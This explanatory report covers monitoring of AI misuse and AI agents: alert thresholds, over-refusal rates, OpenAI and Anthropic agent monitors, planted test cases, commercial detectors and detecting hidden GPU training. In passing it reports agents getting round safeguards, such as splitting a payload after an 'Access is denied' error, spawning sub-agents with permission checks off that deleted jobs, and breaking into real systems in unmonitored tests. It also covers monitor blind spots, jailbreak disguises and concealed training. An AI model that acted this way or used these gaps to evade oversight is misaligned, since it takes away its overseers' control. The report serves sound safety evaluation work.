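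Suppose that B is $10,000 and that a wrongful suspension costs $2,000 in all. The operator should suspend an account automatically only if p is above 2,000 / 12,000, or about 17%. For the two-stage monitor, p is 45% if its errors are independent, which is high enough, but only 12% if its false alarms are correlated as in the example. The threshold for human review can be lower because C is smaller. If C is only $50, the threshold is about 0.5%.

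The rule applies to each session, so some flagged sessions may not be worth reviewing even though the average probability of harm across all flagged sessions, 0.9%, is above 0.5%. Suppose the 1,000 sessions with the highest scores include 80 of the harmful ones, and the other 9,090 include ten. In the second group, p is about 0.1%. Reviewing that group would avert $100,000 of harm but cost about $454,000, so the operator should raise the threshold to exclude those sessions. To set the threshold, the operator needs to know the probability of harm for sessions just above it. A score of 0.80 gives that probability only if someone has checked that about 80% of sessions with that score are harmful.

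For catastrophic misuse, B is very large and the cut-off falls almost to zero. OpenAI's August rules for the most serious alerts follow this logic. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule is reasonable if a pause does far less harm than a breach, but hard to sustain if such alerts come many times a day.

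### Who gets refused by mistake

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder benchmark written by experts. Exam questions differ from real requests, and the classifiers refused few requests in ordinary traffic, but the result suggests that a research chemist would meet far more false alarms than a school student. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, so an operator can reduce false alarms somewhat by using more computing power.

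More recent tests in biology also found high rates of false refusal. *BioFirewall* (2026) had language models screen genetic sequences for hazards, and some models refused the task. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the benign ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The gap between the two models is large on benign sequences but could be due to chance on toxins. If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 450 benign sequences for every toxin it refused, and Opus 4.8 about 86.

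A refusal also doesn't prove that the model recognised a hazard. *BioFirewall* calculated its results both with refusals counted as hazard warnings and with refusals left out, and the detection rates differed by a factor of about ten. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking how the evaluators counted refusals.

A low rate of false refusals may simply mean that a model refuses very little. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and set 95% as the minimum expected refusal rate. Seven models refused between 9% and 73% of the time. Every refusal from Anthropic's models came from a separate content filter, so those results reflect the filter at least as much as the models. Fifteen prompts is a small test, but a useful check on any claim that a model rarely refuses legitimate requests.

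### OpenAI's thousand alerts

At ten minutes an alert, the 10,090 alerts from the first stage in the example would take about 1,680 hours to review. If the 10 million sessions were one week's traffic, the operator would need 42 full-time reviewers. Adding the second stage would reduce the alerts to about 181 if the two stages' errors were independent, and one person could review them in 30 hours.

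The best published figures from a real AI monitor suggest a much lighter load for human reviewers. Tarre reports that OpenAI's coding monitor, which used the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of the session ending and gave suspicious ones a category and a severity level. About 1,000 conversations, roughly seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

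If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts made up at most 0.005% of sessions, so the false-positive rate at that level can't have been much higher. The monitor in the example, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would have raised 20,000 false alerts over 20 million sessions.

The monitor's precision can't be calculated from these figures. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the defences, and OpenAI did not say how many, or how many of the rest were genuine. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure missed cases in real traffic, so the detection rate is unknown. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but a person could notice those incidents without it. It also got a perfect score in a test with agents that tried to sabotage code, which OpenAI considers easier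 in several respects than real use. Seven alerts a day could mean that the agents usually behaved well, or that the threshold was too high.

OpenAI reports one practical benefit. After an agent got an "Access is denied" error, it tried several ways around it, including splitting a payload into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but didn't stop.

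The August announcement describes wider coverage and a target of issuing alerts within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. It gives no alert counts, so it is unclear how the expansion affects reviewers' workload.

### Hospital staff and the Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals have much longer experience with sending alerts to busy people. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic, which sells a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment can save lives, so the model repeatedly scores patients' risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

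*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model triggered alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the model's precision at 12%, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

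Doctors already knew about some of the cases the model detected, so B in the threshold rule was close to zero for those alerts. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model "identified only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

Epic had reported much better performance. The researchers attributed the gap to differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic had developed the model with billing records and treated sepsis as starting when clinicians began to treat it. That made the task easier, since a clinician who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

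Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. The workload a monitor creates may therefore become unmanageable in an emergency, when its alerts might matter most.

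Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that it outperformed the first version at every site. When they set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of cases, the thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so an operator can't safely copy a threshold from another site.

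Precision ranged from 13% to 26% per visit and depended heavily on the base rate. At Oregon Health & Science University, the model flagged 12% of patients without sepsis, and its precision was 26%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, but its precision was lower, at 20%, because sepsis was less than a third as common among the patients analyzed.

The results look worse when counted by individual alert instead of by patient. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues made the same comparison in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), using 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, but 24 when they counted each prediction. An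 AI operator could understate its reviewers' workload in the same way if it publishes precision per account but sends reviewers an alert for every suspicious message.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for some hours after the first. The four-site study recommends this, although it notes that muting can't make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's ability to tell patients with sepsis from those without it fell almost to the level of chance. They think early false alarms suppressed later alerts that came closer to the start of sepsis. Their study is a preprint about one hospital network, and it used a version of the model not adjusted to local patients. But an AI operator that mutes alerts about an account after clearing it once could easily miss later misuse in the same way, especially if an attacker first sets off an alarm on purpose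 with something harmless.

These studies measure accuracy and workload. None shows how many patients died because staff had stopped responding to alerts, or whether the second version saves lives.

### Banks that report too much

Banks in many countries have to monitor customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, argues that heavy fines for missing a case can make this system less useful. In his model, a share α of transactions is money laundering, and the bank receives a signal about each transaction that is correct with probability δ. If the bank reports only transactions with a bad signal, the probability that a reported transaction is laundering is

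αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)).

With α at 1% and δ at 90%, the probability that a reported transaction is laundering is about 8%, eight times what it was before the report. But the government fines the bank only for laundering that it failed to report. If the fine is high enough, the bank also reports transactions with a good signal, to be safe. Once it reports everything, the probability that a reported transaction is laundering is back to 1%, so investigators learn nothing from the reports.

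In the threshold rule, the bank's B is the fine it avoids and its C is the cost of filing a report. Neither includes the time investigators waste. Takáts proposes lower fines, and a fee for each report to give the bank a reason to hold back weak ones.

US data fit this account. Banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Takáts claims only that the data are consistent with the theory. Two national trends over less than a decade can't establish the cause, since prosecutors' priorities or launderers' methods may also have changed.

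Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports increased and the quality of information fell in most countries, but that the Netherlands got fewer and better reports. Unger and van Waarden attribute this partly to differences in legal institutions and culture. In Italy, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections. It found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. So stronger pressure doesn't always lead banks to file too many uninformative reports. The effect may depend on whether inspectors check the quality of reports or just punish omissions.

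The reports are also useful in ways that counting true and false alarms does not measure. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US agency that collects them, records 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the tax authority opened began with a filing by a bank or other business, but in 88.6% of the investigations, the main suspect already had at least one filing on record. Investigators seem to use the reports largely as an archive to search once they have a suspect. An AI company could likewise store low-scoring alerts unread and search them when an account comes under suspicion for other reasons. It would then hold records about many innocent people.

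An AI company that reviews its own alerts spends staff time on the false ones, so it has less reason than a bank to produce too many. But if a law required AI companies to report suspected misuse to a government agency, and punished them only for cases they failed to report, they would have the same incentive as banks to report almost everything.

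## Measuring what a monitor misses

A monitor may raise no alerts because there is nothing to find or because it is missing everything. Anthropic had this problem with the contractors who chat with its models to produce training data. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 of them used the models with the classifiers that block biological misuse turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flags, so for eleven months there were no flags to review, whatever the contractors asked.

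Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's staff or people paid to test the defences. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62. So there was probably little to find, but Anthropic could not have known that from the lack of flags.

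Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 and discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems as early as April, in tests that ran without the usual monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a wider search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The search found an incident from January that nobody had noticed until August.

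An operator has four main ways to look for missed cases before an accident reveals them.

| Check | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Detection rate and delay at every stage | Real cases may be harder to spot |
| Random human review of unflagged activity | How common harm is in what the monitor let through | Needs enormous samples when harm is rare |
| Independent reports from users, staff or victims | Misses anywhere, including outside the monitor's coverage | People mostly report harm that is easy to see |
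| A second monitor | Cases the main monitor missed, and a rough total | Both monitors may miss the same cases |

### Planting test cases

A planted test case is an artificial harmful case that the operator inserts to see whether the monitoring process catches it. The operator knows how many cases it planted, so it can calculate a detection rate directly, which it can't do for real misuse.

For the scam monitor, the procedure might go like this:

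1. People who did not build the monitor write realistic scam conversations, based on past cases and on kinds of scam the company has not yet seen. They keep them away from the monitor's developers, who might otherwise tune it to them.
2. They send the conversations through ordinary-looking accounts, so that the usual sampling, filters and queues apply. Reviewers don't know which cases are artificial. One person keeps a list, to stop anyone from reporting a fictional scammer to the police.
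3. For each case, they record separately whether the monitor flagged it, whether it reached a human reviewer, whether the reviewer escalated it, and how long each step took.

Suppose the company plants 200 conversations and gets these invented results:

| Stage | Cases | Share of previous stage | Share of all planted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor flagged the case | 170 | 85% | 85% |
| Case reached a human reviewer | 102 | 60% | 51% |
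| Reviewer escalated the case | 85 | 83% | 42.5% |

The company could truthfully advertise an 85% detection rate, though the whole process catches half that. The table also shows that sending every flagged case to a reviewer would help more than perfecting the monitor. A perfect monitor would raise the final figure only to 50% if the later stages stayed the same. Sending every flagged case to a reviewer would raise it to about 71%, although the reviewers would also have to read many more false alarms.

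A planted case that nobody escalates has no delay to record, so an average delay would cover only the 85 escalated cases and ignore the other 115. The share of all planted cases escalated within an hour, a day and a week is a better measure.

Airports have used planted cases for decades. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, the software reveals that it was artificial and records a hit. Otherwise, it records a miss. Authorities generally keep the detection rates secret, but related experiments suggest how to interpret them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one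 image in 100 did. Frequent planted cases may therefore keep reviewers alert, but the detection rate measured with them could overstate how much reviewers catch when planted cases are rare.

Threat images test only whether a screener can read an X-ray. Undercover testers who carry mock weapons through security test the rest of the checkpoint too. ABC News reported in 2015 that US screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. In one test, a metal detector went off, but the officer who searched the tester missed a fake bomb taped to his back. If the government had tested only the metal detector, it would have counted the alarm as a success.

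### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In 2026, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, assessed the public evidence on this in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. The paper covers monitors that read transcripts of what AI companies' internal agents have already done. Only OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have published anything about such monitoring. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a model might take.

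OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but GovAI objects that employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor also found incidents that employees might have missed. This shows that the monitor is useful, but not how many incidents both it and employees missed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the rates at which the company's monitor flagged synthetic attacks: 91% of 187 transcripts with subtle attacks, all 37 in a simpler set, 98% of a set of 46, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include an attack. In real use, the monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model filtered out common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the filter, so nobody knew how many of the attacks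 that the monitor caught would have reached the researcher.

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of use
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they are meant to stand for.

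*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* later disclosed sampling rates of 100% for responses with extended reasoning in the most common agent set-ups, 0.2% for other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% for all remaining traffic. The blogger points out that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picked exchanges independently at that rate, it would have about an 18% chance of examining at least one exchange in a session of 100. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most capable models.

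One small test is relevant to the second recommendation. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, according to its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The later filter, which discards 95% of what the monitor flags, let four of them through to researchers. With five cases, the true share of such transcripts that the filter lets through could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not test the corresponding filter for its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without checking how many real cases the new versions discard.

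In two real incidents, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filter concentrated on signs of more dangerous behaviour. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, in Anthropic's August figures, filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the true alarms. He considers this tolerable if the losses are roughly random, since a model that misbehaves repeatedly will still get caught, but a serious problem if they follow a pattern.

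Anthropic's results vary a lot with the test, which also supports GovAI's point about realism. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning flagged 96% of one set of transcripts chosen for stealth, but only 72% of a set of individual pieces of synthetic reasoning. Another monitor caught 87% of the attacks in a hard benchmark, but 63% when the attack followed a long stretch of harmless activity. An operator could therefore greatly overstate how well its monitor works by publishing only its best figure.

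The third and fourth recommendations seem furthest from being met. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. The known delays of three months or more in its cyber evaluations come from unmonitored runs, so we can't use them to judge how quickly the monitoring works where it is in place.

### How many tests are enough

A monitor that catches every planted case may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is p and the operator plants n independent cases, the probability of no misses is (1 − p)^n. When the monitor misses none, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is the p for which this probability is 5%. Taking logarithms, and approximating ln(1 − p) as −p for small p, gives a limit of about 3/n.

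| Planted cases, none missed | Upper 95% limit on miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

For Anthropic's 37 successes out of 37, the limit is about 8%. The 3/n approximation is poor for very small samples. For five out of five, it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%, though both are too high to be reassuring. A single miss also raises the limit considerably, from 1% to about 1.6% in a sample of 300.

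The cases have to be independent for this to work. If a tester writes one scam message and has a model reword it 300 times, a monitor that catches the original will probably catch all 300, and the operator learns little more than it would from one case. The limit also applies only to the kinds of case in the test. Someone trying to evade the monitor can keep looking for a kind it misses, so operators also need adversarial testing, in which skilled people try to get past the monitor. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring this way and found several new weaknesses. The best attack got past one of the monitors nearly every time. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find and use such weaknesses unaided, but it has not tested the whole process against adversarial transcripts.

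The 3/n rule also applies to random human review of unflagged activity, which needs a very large sample when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a monitor examined 10 million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and missed ten. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged sessions and find nothing harmful. The upper limit on the rate of missed harm is then 0.1%, or about 10,000 sessions. The monitor caught 90 harmful sessions, so the reviewers couldn't rule out a detection rate below 1%. To show that it had missed no more than ten, they would have to read about 3 million sessions and find none harmful.

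Random review is therefore best for common kinds of harm. If one unflagged conversation in 50 contains harassment, reviewers who read 300 should find about six cases. For rarer kinds, the operator can review a larger share of the sessions where misses are more likely, such as those that scored just below the alarm threshold, and then adjust for the uneven sampling. If reviewers read 1,000 of 5,000 such sessions and find one that is harmful, the best estimate is that about five of the 5,000 are harmful. This won't help with harmful sessions that the monitor scored as completely innocent, so reviewers should still sample some sessions from all unflagged activity.

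The reviewers also have to recognise harm, and the operator has to publish how much they read. Anthropic says its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by searching for particular text, or in other ways that did not depend on a model's score, and found few important misses. That is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts were chosen at random, so we can't calculate an upper limit on the share of harm missed.

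### Estimating the total from two monitors

An operator can also compare two monitors to estimate how many cases it missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose two monitors examine the same activity, and reviewers confirm that one found 60 harmful cases and the other 50, with 30 in common. Of the 50 cases that monitor B found, monitor A caught 30, or 60%. If that is A's detection rate for all harmful cases, then the 60 cases it found are 60% of the total. The total is therefore

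60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the monitors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different cases, so they missed an estimated 20. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115, so the monitors may have missed as few as four cases or as many as 35.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the monitors' errors are independent. Suppose there were 150 harmful cases, and 50 were in a language that neither monitor could read. The monitors would still find 60 and 50 cases, with 30 in common, so the operator would still estimate a total of 100. It could not tell from the counts that it had missed 70 cases rather than 20.

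This can happen even when the blind spot is only partial. Suppose there are 200 harmful cases, half easy to catch and half hard, and two monitors each catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Each monitor finds 80 + 20 = 100 cases, and 64 + 4 = 68 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147, which implies that both monitors missed about 15 cases. They actually both missed 68. Because both monitors are better at catching easy cases, they find more of the same cases than independent monitors would, and this larger overlap lowers the estimate.

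OpenAI's comparison with its employees' reports is hard to interpret for the same reason. We could treat the employees as the second monitor. Suppose they reported ten incidents, and OpenAI's monitor found those ten and 190 others. The formula estimates a total of 200 × 10 / 10 = 200 incidents, which would mean the monitor missed none. But if employees report only blatant incidents, which software also finds easily, we would get this result however many subtle incidents both had missed.

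Monitors that specialise in different kinds of harm cause the opposite error. If one is good at finding romance scams and the other at finding fake invoices, they will flag few of the same cases, and the estimate will be too high. Shared blind spots are probably the more common problem, since many monitors use similar models and training data, so it is usually safest to treat the estimated number of misses as a minimum. Victims' reports to a bank can make a good second source, because they don't depend on how a scammer worded a message to a chatbot.

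Independent reports can also reveal misses that comparing two monitors would not, because neither monitor examined the activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee's agent on a sensitive computing cluster started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted many jobs. None of the agents was monitored, and Anthropic learned of them only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

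### How commercial detectors performed

Companies that build on somebody else's model often buy a misuse detector instead of making one. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tested five such products on the BELLS benchmark and concluded that none was good enough for high-stakes use.

BELLS separately varies how harmful a request is and whether the user disguises it with a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It has 990 plain requests, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. The requests cover 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and weapons. Half of a detector's score depends on avoiding false alarms on plain benign requests, and a quarter each on its detection rates for plain and disguised harmful requests.

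Several products detected the jailbreak format rather than the harmful request. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded requests in some highly dangerous categories, including weapons and malware. Some products flagged everything written in a jailbreak format, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the requests in some very simple ones. A buyer who tested these products only with well-known jailbreaks would have badly overestimated them.

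General-purpose language models did better than the specialised products when the researchers simply asked them whether a request was harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also reports a preliminary trial in which a vote among three models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%. The trial used only 100 prompts, some of them benign, so the improvement comes from a handful of cases at most.

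A model that can recognise a harmful request may answer it anyway. On about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a request it had classified as harmful or refused one it had classified as benign. So even a capable model may need a separate monitor to check the requests it receives, and this could be another copy of the same model.

The researchers ran the main tests in January and February 2025, so the rankings may not apply to current products. They also could not test the monitors that large AI companies use internally. *BELLS-O* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers the operational trade-offs of monitors. Benchmarks that score detectors in isolation, such as BELLS, can help an operator choose a monitor, but the operator still has to plant test cases in its own system to find out how many reach a person who can act on them.

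## Detecting what computing hardware is being used for

Workload classification uses signals such as power draw to tell training from inference. Unlike the monitors discussed so far, it doesn't need to examine text or an agent's actions. The distinction between training and inference matters for any rule that applies only to training.

### Signals a provider can collect

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A provider can monitor them with several kinds of signal:

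- Billing records show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, but not what the chips did.
- Utilisation is the share of time that a chip is busy.
- Memory readings show how much data the chip is holding and how heavily it is moving that data.
- Network traffic shows how much data passes between chips or machines, without showing its content. GPUs that train one model together have to exchange results constantly.
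- Power readings show how much electricity a chip, a rack of machines or a whole building draws.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Billing records are ready now, but each company's records cover only its own machines. Workload classification is ready where customers cooperate. On a dataset from an MIT computing cluster, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. A tamper-resistant counter on the chip that adds up every operation would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

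A high power reading alone is rarely enough to tell what the hardware is being used for. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A large climate simulation could draw as much power.

### Why training and inference leave different traces

Inference consists of forward passes, in which the model computes an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's weights contributed to the error in the output, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights to reduce that error.

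Training requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which training drew more power than inference. But total energy alone can't distinguish training from inference, since an inference job that processes three times as much text uses about the same amount.

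The timing of the power draw is more informative. During training, the optimiser update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the GPU does less arithmetic and briefly draws less power. When many GPUs train one model, they also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second, and draw less power during the exchange. A server answering users' requests has no such steady rhythm, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch it is processing.

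Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a simpler measure, the amount of arithmetic a job performs for each byte it fetches from memory, could identify training. Of 286 set-ups that weren't training, 101 fell within the range typical of training, so a monitor has to examine how the readings change over time.

### From readings to a decision

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works as follows:

1. Software reads nine counters built into each GPU once a second. They cover utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic to the rest of the computer.
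2. The software cuts the readings into 30-second windows and starts a new window every 15 seconds.
3. It summarises each window in 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much the power varies, and how regularly it rises and falls.
4. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, estimates the probability that the window shows training.
5. The software flags the window if that probability is above a threshold. A regulator who is worried about missing a training run would set a lower threshold than a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers.

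The version meant for deployment uses two forests, one to separate AI from other work and one to separate training from inference. The second uses only patterns, not the absolute levels of power and memory use, which differ between GPU models.

The researchers tested the classifier on 1,404 runs of AI and other workloads, including 421 in which they had disguised the training. The runs used nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. The classifier classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%.

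The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware when trained on a variety of GPUs. With one GPU model left out of the training data, it correctly classified at least 99% of windows of undisguised work on that model. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

It is less clear how the classifier would perform in a commercial data centre. No run used more than eight GPUs, while developers train the largest models on many machines. The tests also left out some common kinds of work, such as inference for many users at once and routine data processing. If the classifier mistakes any of these for training, the real false-positive rate will be higher than 3.06%.

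### Measuring power from outside the computer

A machine's owner could alter the software that reads its counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The probe took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, and trained a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work.

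The classifier reached 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Accuracy stayed above 92% when the researchers cut the sampling rate by a factor of up to 256, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough. However, the inference recordings covered only prompt reading, while a real chatbot also spends much of its time generating text.

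Such detailed measurements can reveal private information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's design and weights from a chip's physical emissions. A monitoring programme would therefore need rules on who may keep the raw recordings.

Putting a probe on every GPU in a data centre would take a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a single meter on the building's power supply could detect a large training run. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one with a dominant job, either training or inference, and eight smaller background jobs. Their detector divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames, measures the strength of each rhythm in each frame, and looks for a strong rhythm that changes only slowly.

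The detector caught at least 96% of training runs at a false-positive rate of 1% when nobody tried to hide them. It had to follow the rhythm as it drifted, since a standard test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter also has to take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

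The simulated training is partly based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against real data. They used that simulated inference to set the alarm threshold, so the false alarm rate in a real building could be far higher than 1%, or lower.

### Checking work against a declaration

An alternative is to have the operator declare what its hardware will run, and then check that the signal matches. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared this "signature check" with classifiers that look for training. The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared activities were generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The signature check learned only from recordings of those activities and flagged anything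 that looked different.

The table gives the detection rate for the hidden training run that most resembled declared work, and the share of declared text generation that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden training flagged | Declared work flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Signature check | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier | Declared work, non-AI work, open training and other kinds of hidden training | 100% | 1.5% |
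| Classifier without hidden examples | Declared work, non-AI work and open training | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier from separate recordings | Recordings made to Gargiulo and Kulp's design | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Of the 340 windows behind the false-positive rates, the signature check wrongly flagged two and the best classifier five, a difference that could easily be chance. More importantly, the last classifier missed almost all of the hidden training. It was trained on data from the same GPU and probe as the others, but from different workloads. Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged every window of declared prompt-reading as training, and the other missed the hidden run completely. High accuracy in one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to a classifier's performance on somebody else's workloads.

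Kimpson then ran the detectors continuously on a day of recordings with 188 short episodes of hidden training. The signature check and the best classifier both found all 188. The signature check had a median delay of 3.0 seconds and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the GPU was generating text for only about 28 minutes of that time and was otherwise idle. The check raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour during text generation.

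An alarm from the signature check shows only that the work was undeclared. When the GPU ran undeclared, harmless non-AI programs, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. The signature check would suit an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run, but it would be a poor fit for a cloud company whose customers change their work every day.

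The check also depends heavily on its reference recordings. The monitor learns what declared work looks like from one set, and a second set is used to choose the alarm threshold. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the first set but included it in the second. The monitor therefore treated idle time as unusual, which raised the threshold so much that it missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so the fault did not show up in its alarm record.

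A planted test case would have revealed this fault, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of windows of openly run training and the working one flagged all of them. The planted case has to be hard enough to detect, though, because a monitor with contaminated reference recordings missed the best-hidden run but still flagged more than 99% of openly run training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days, because a monitor using a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

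### Detection when operators hide training

All four studies also tested detection of training that the researchers had tried to conceal. The detection rates below are for the most effective concealment in each study.

| Study | Kind of evidence | Detection rate | Cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Laboratory, up to eight GPUs | 43% | Not measured |
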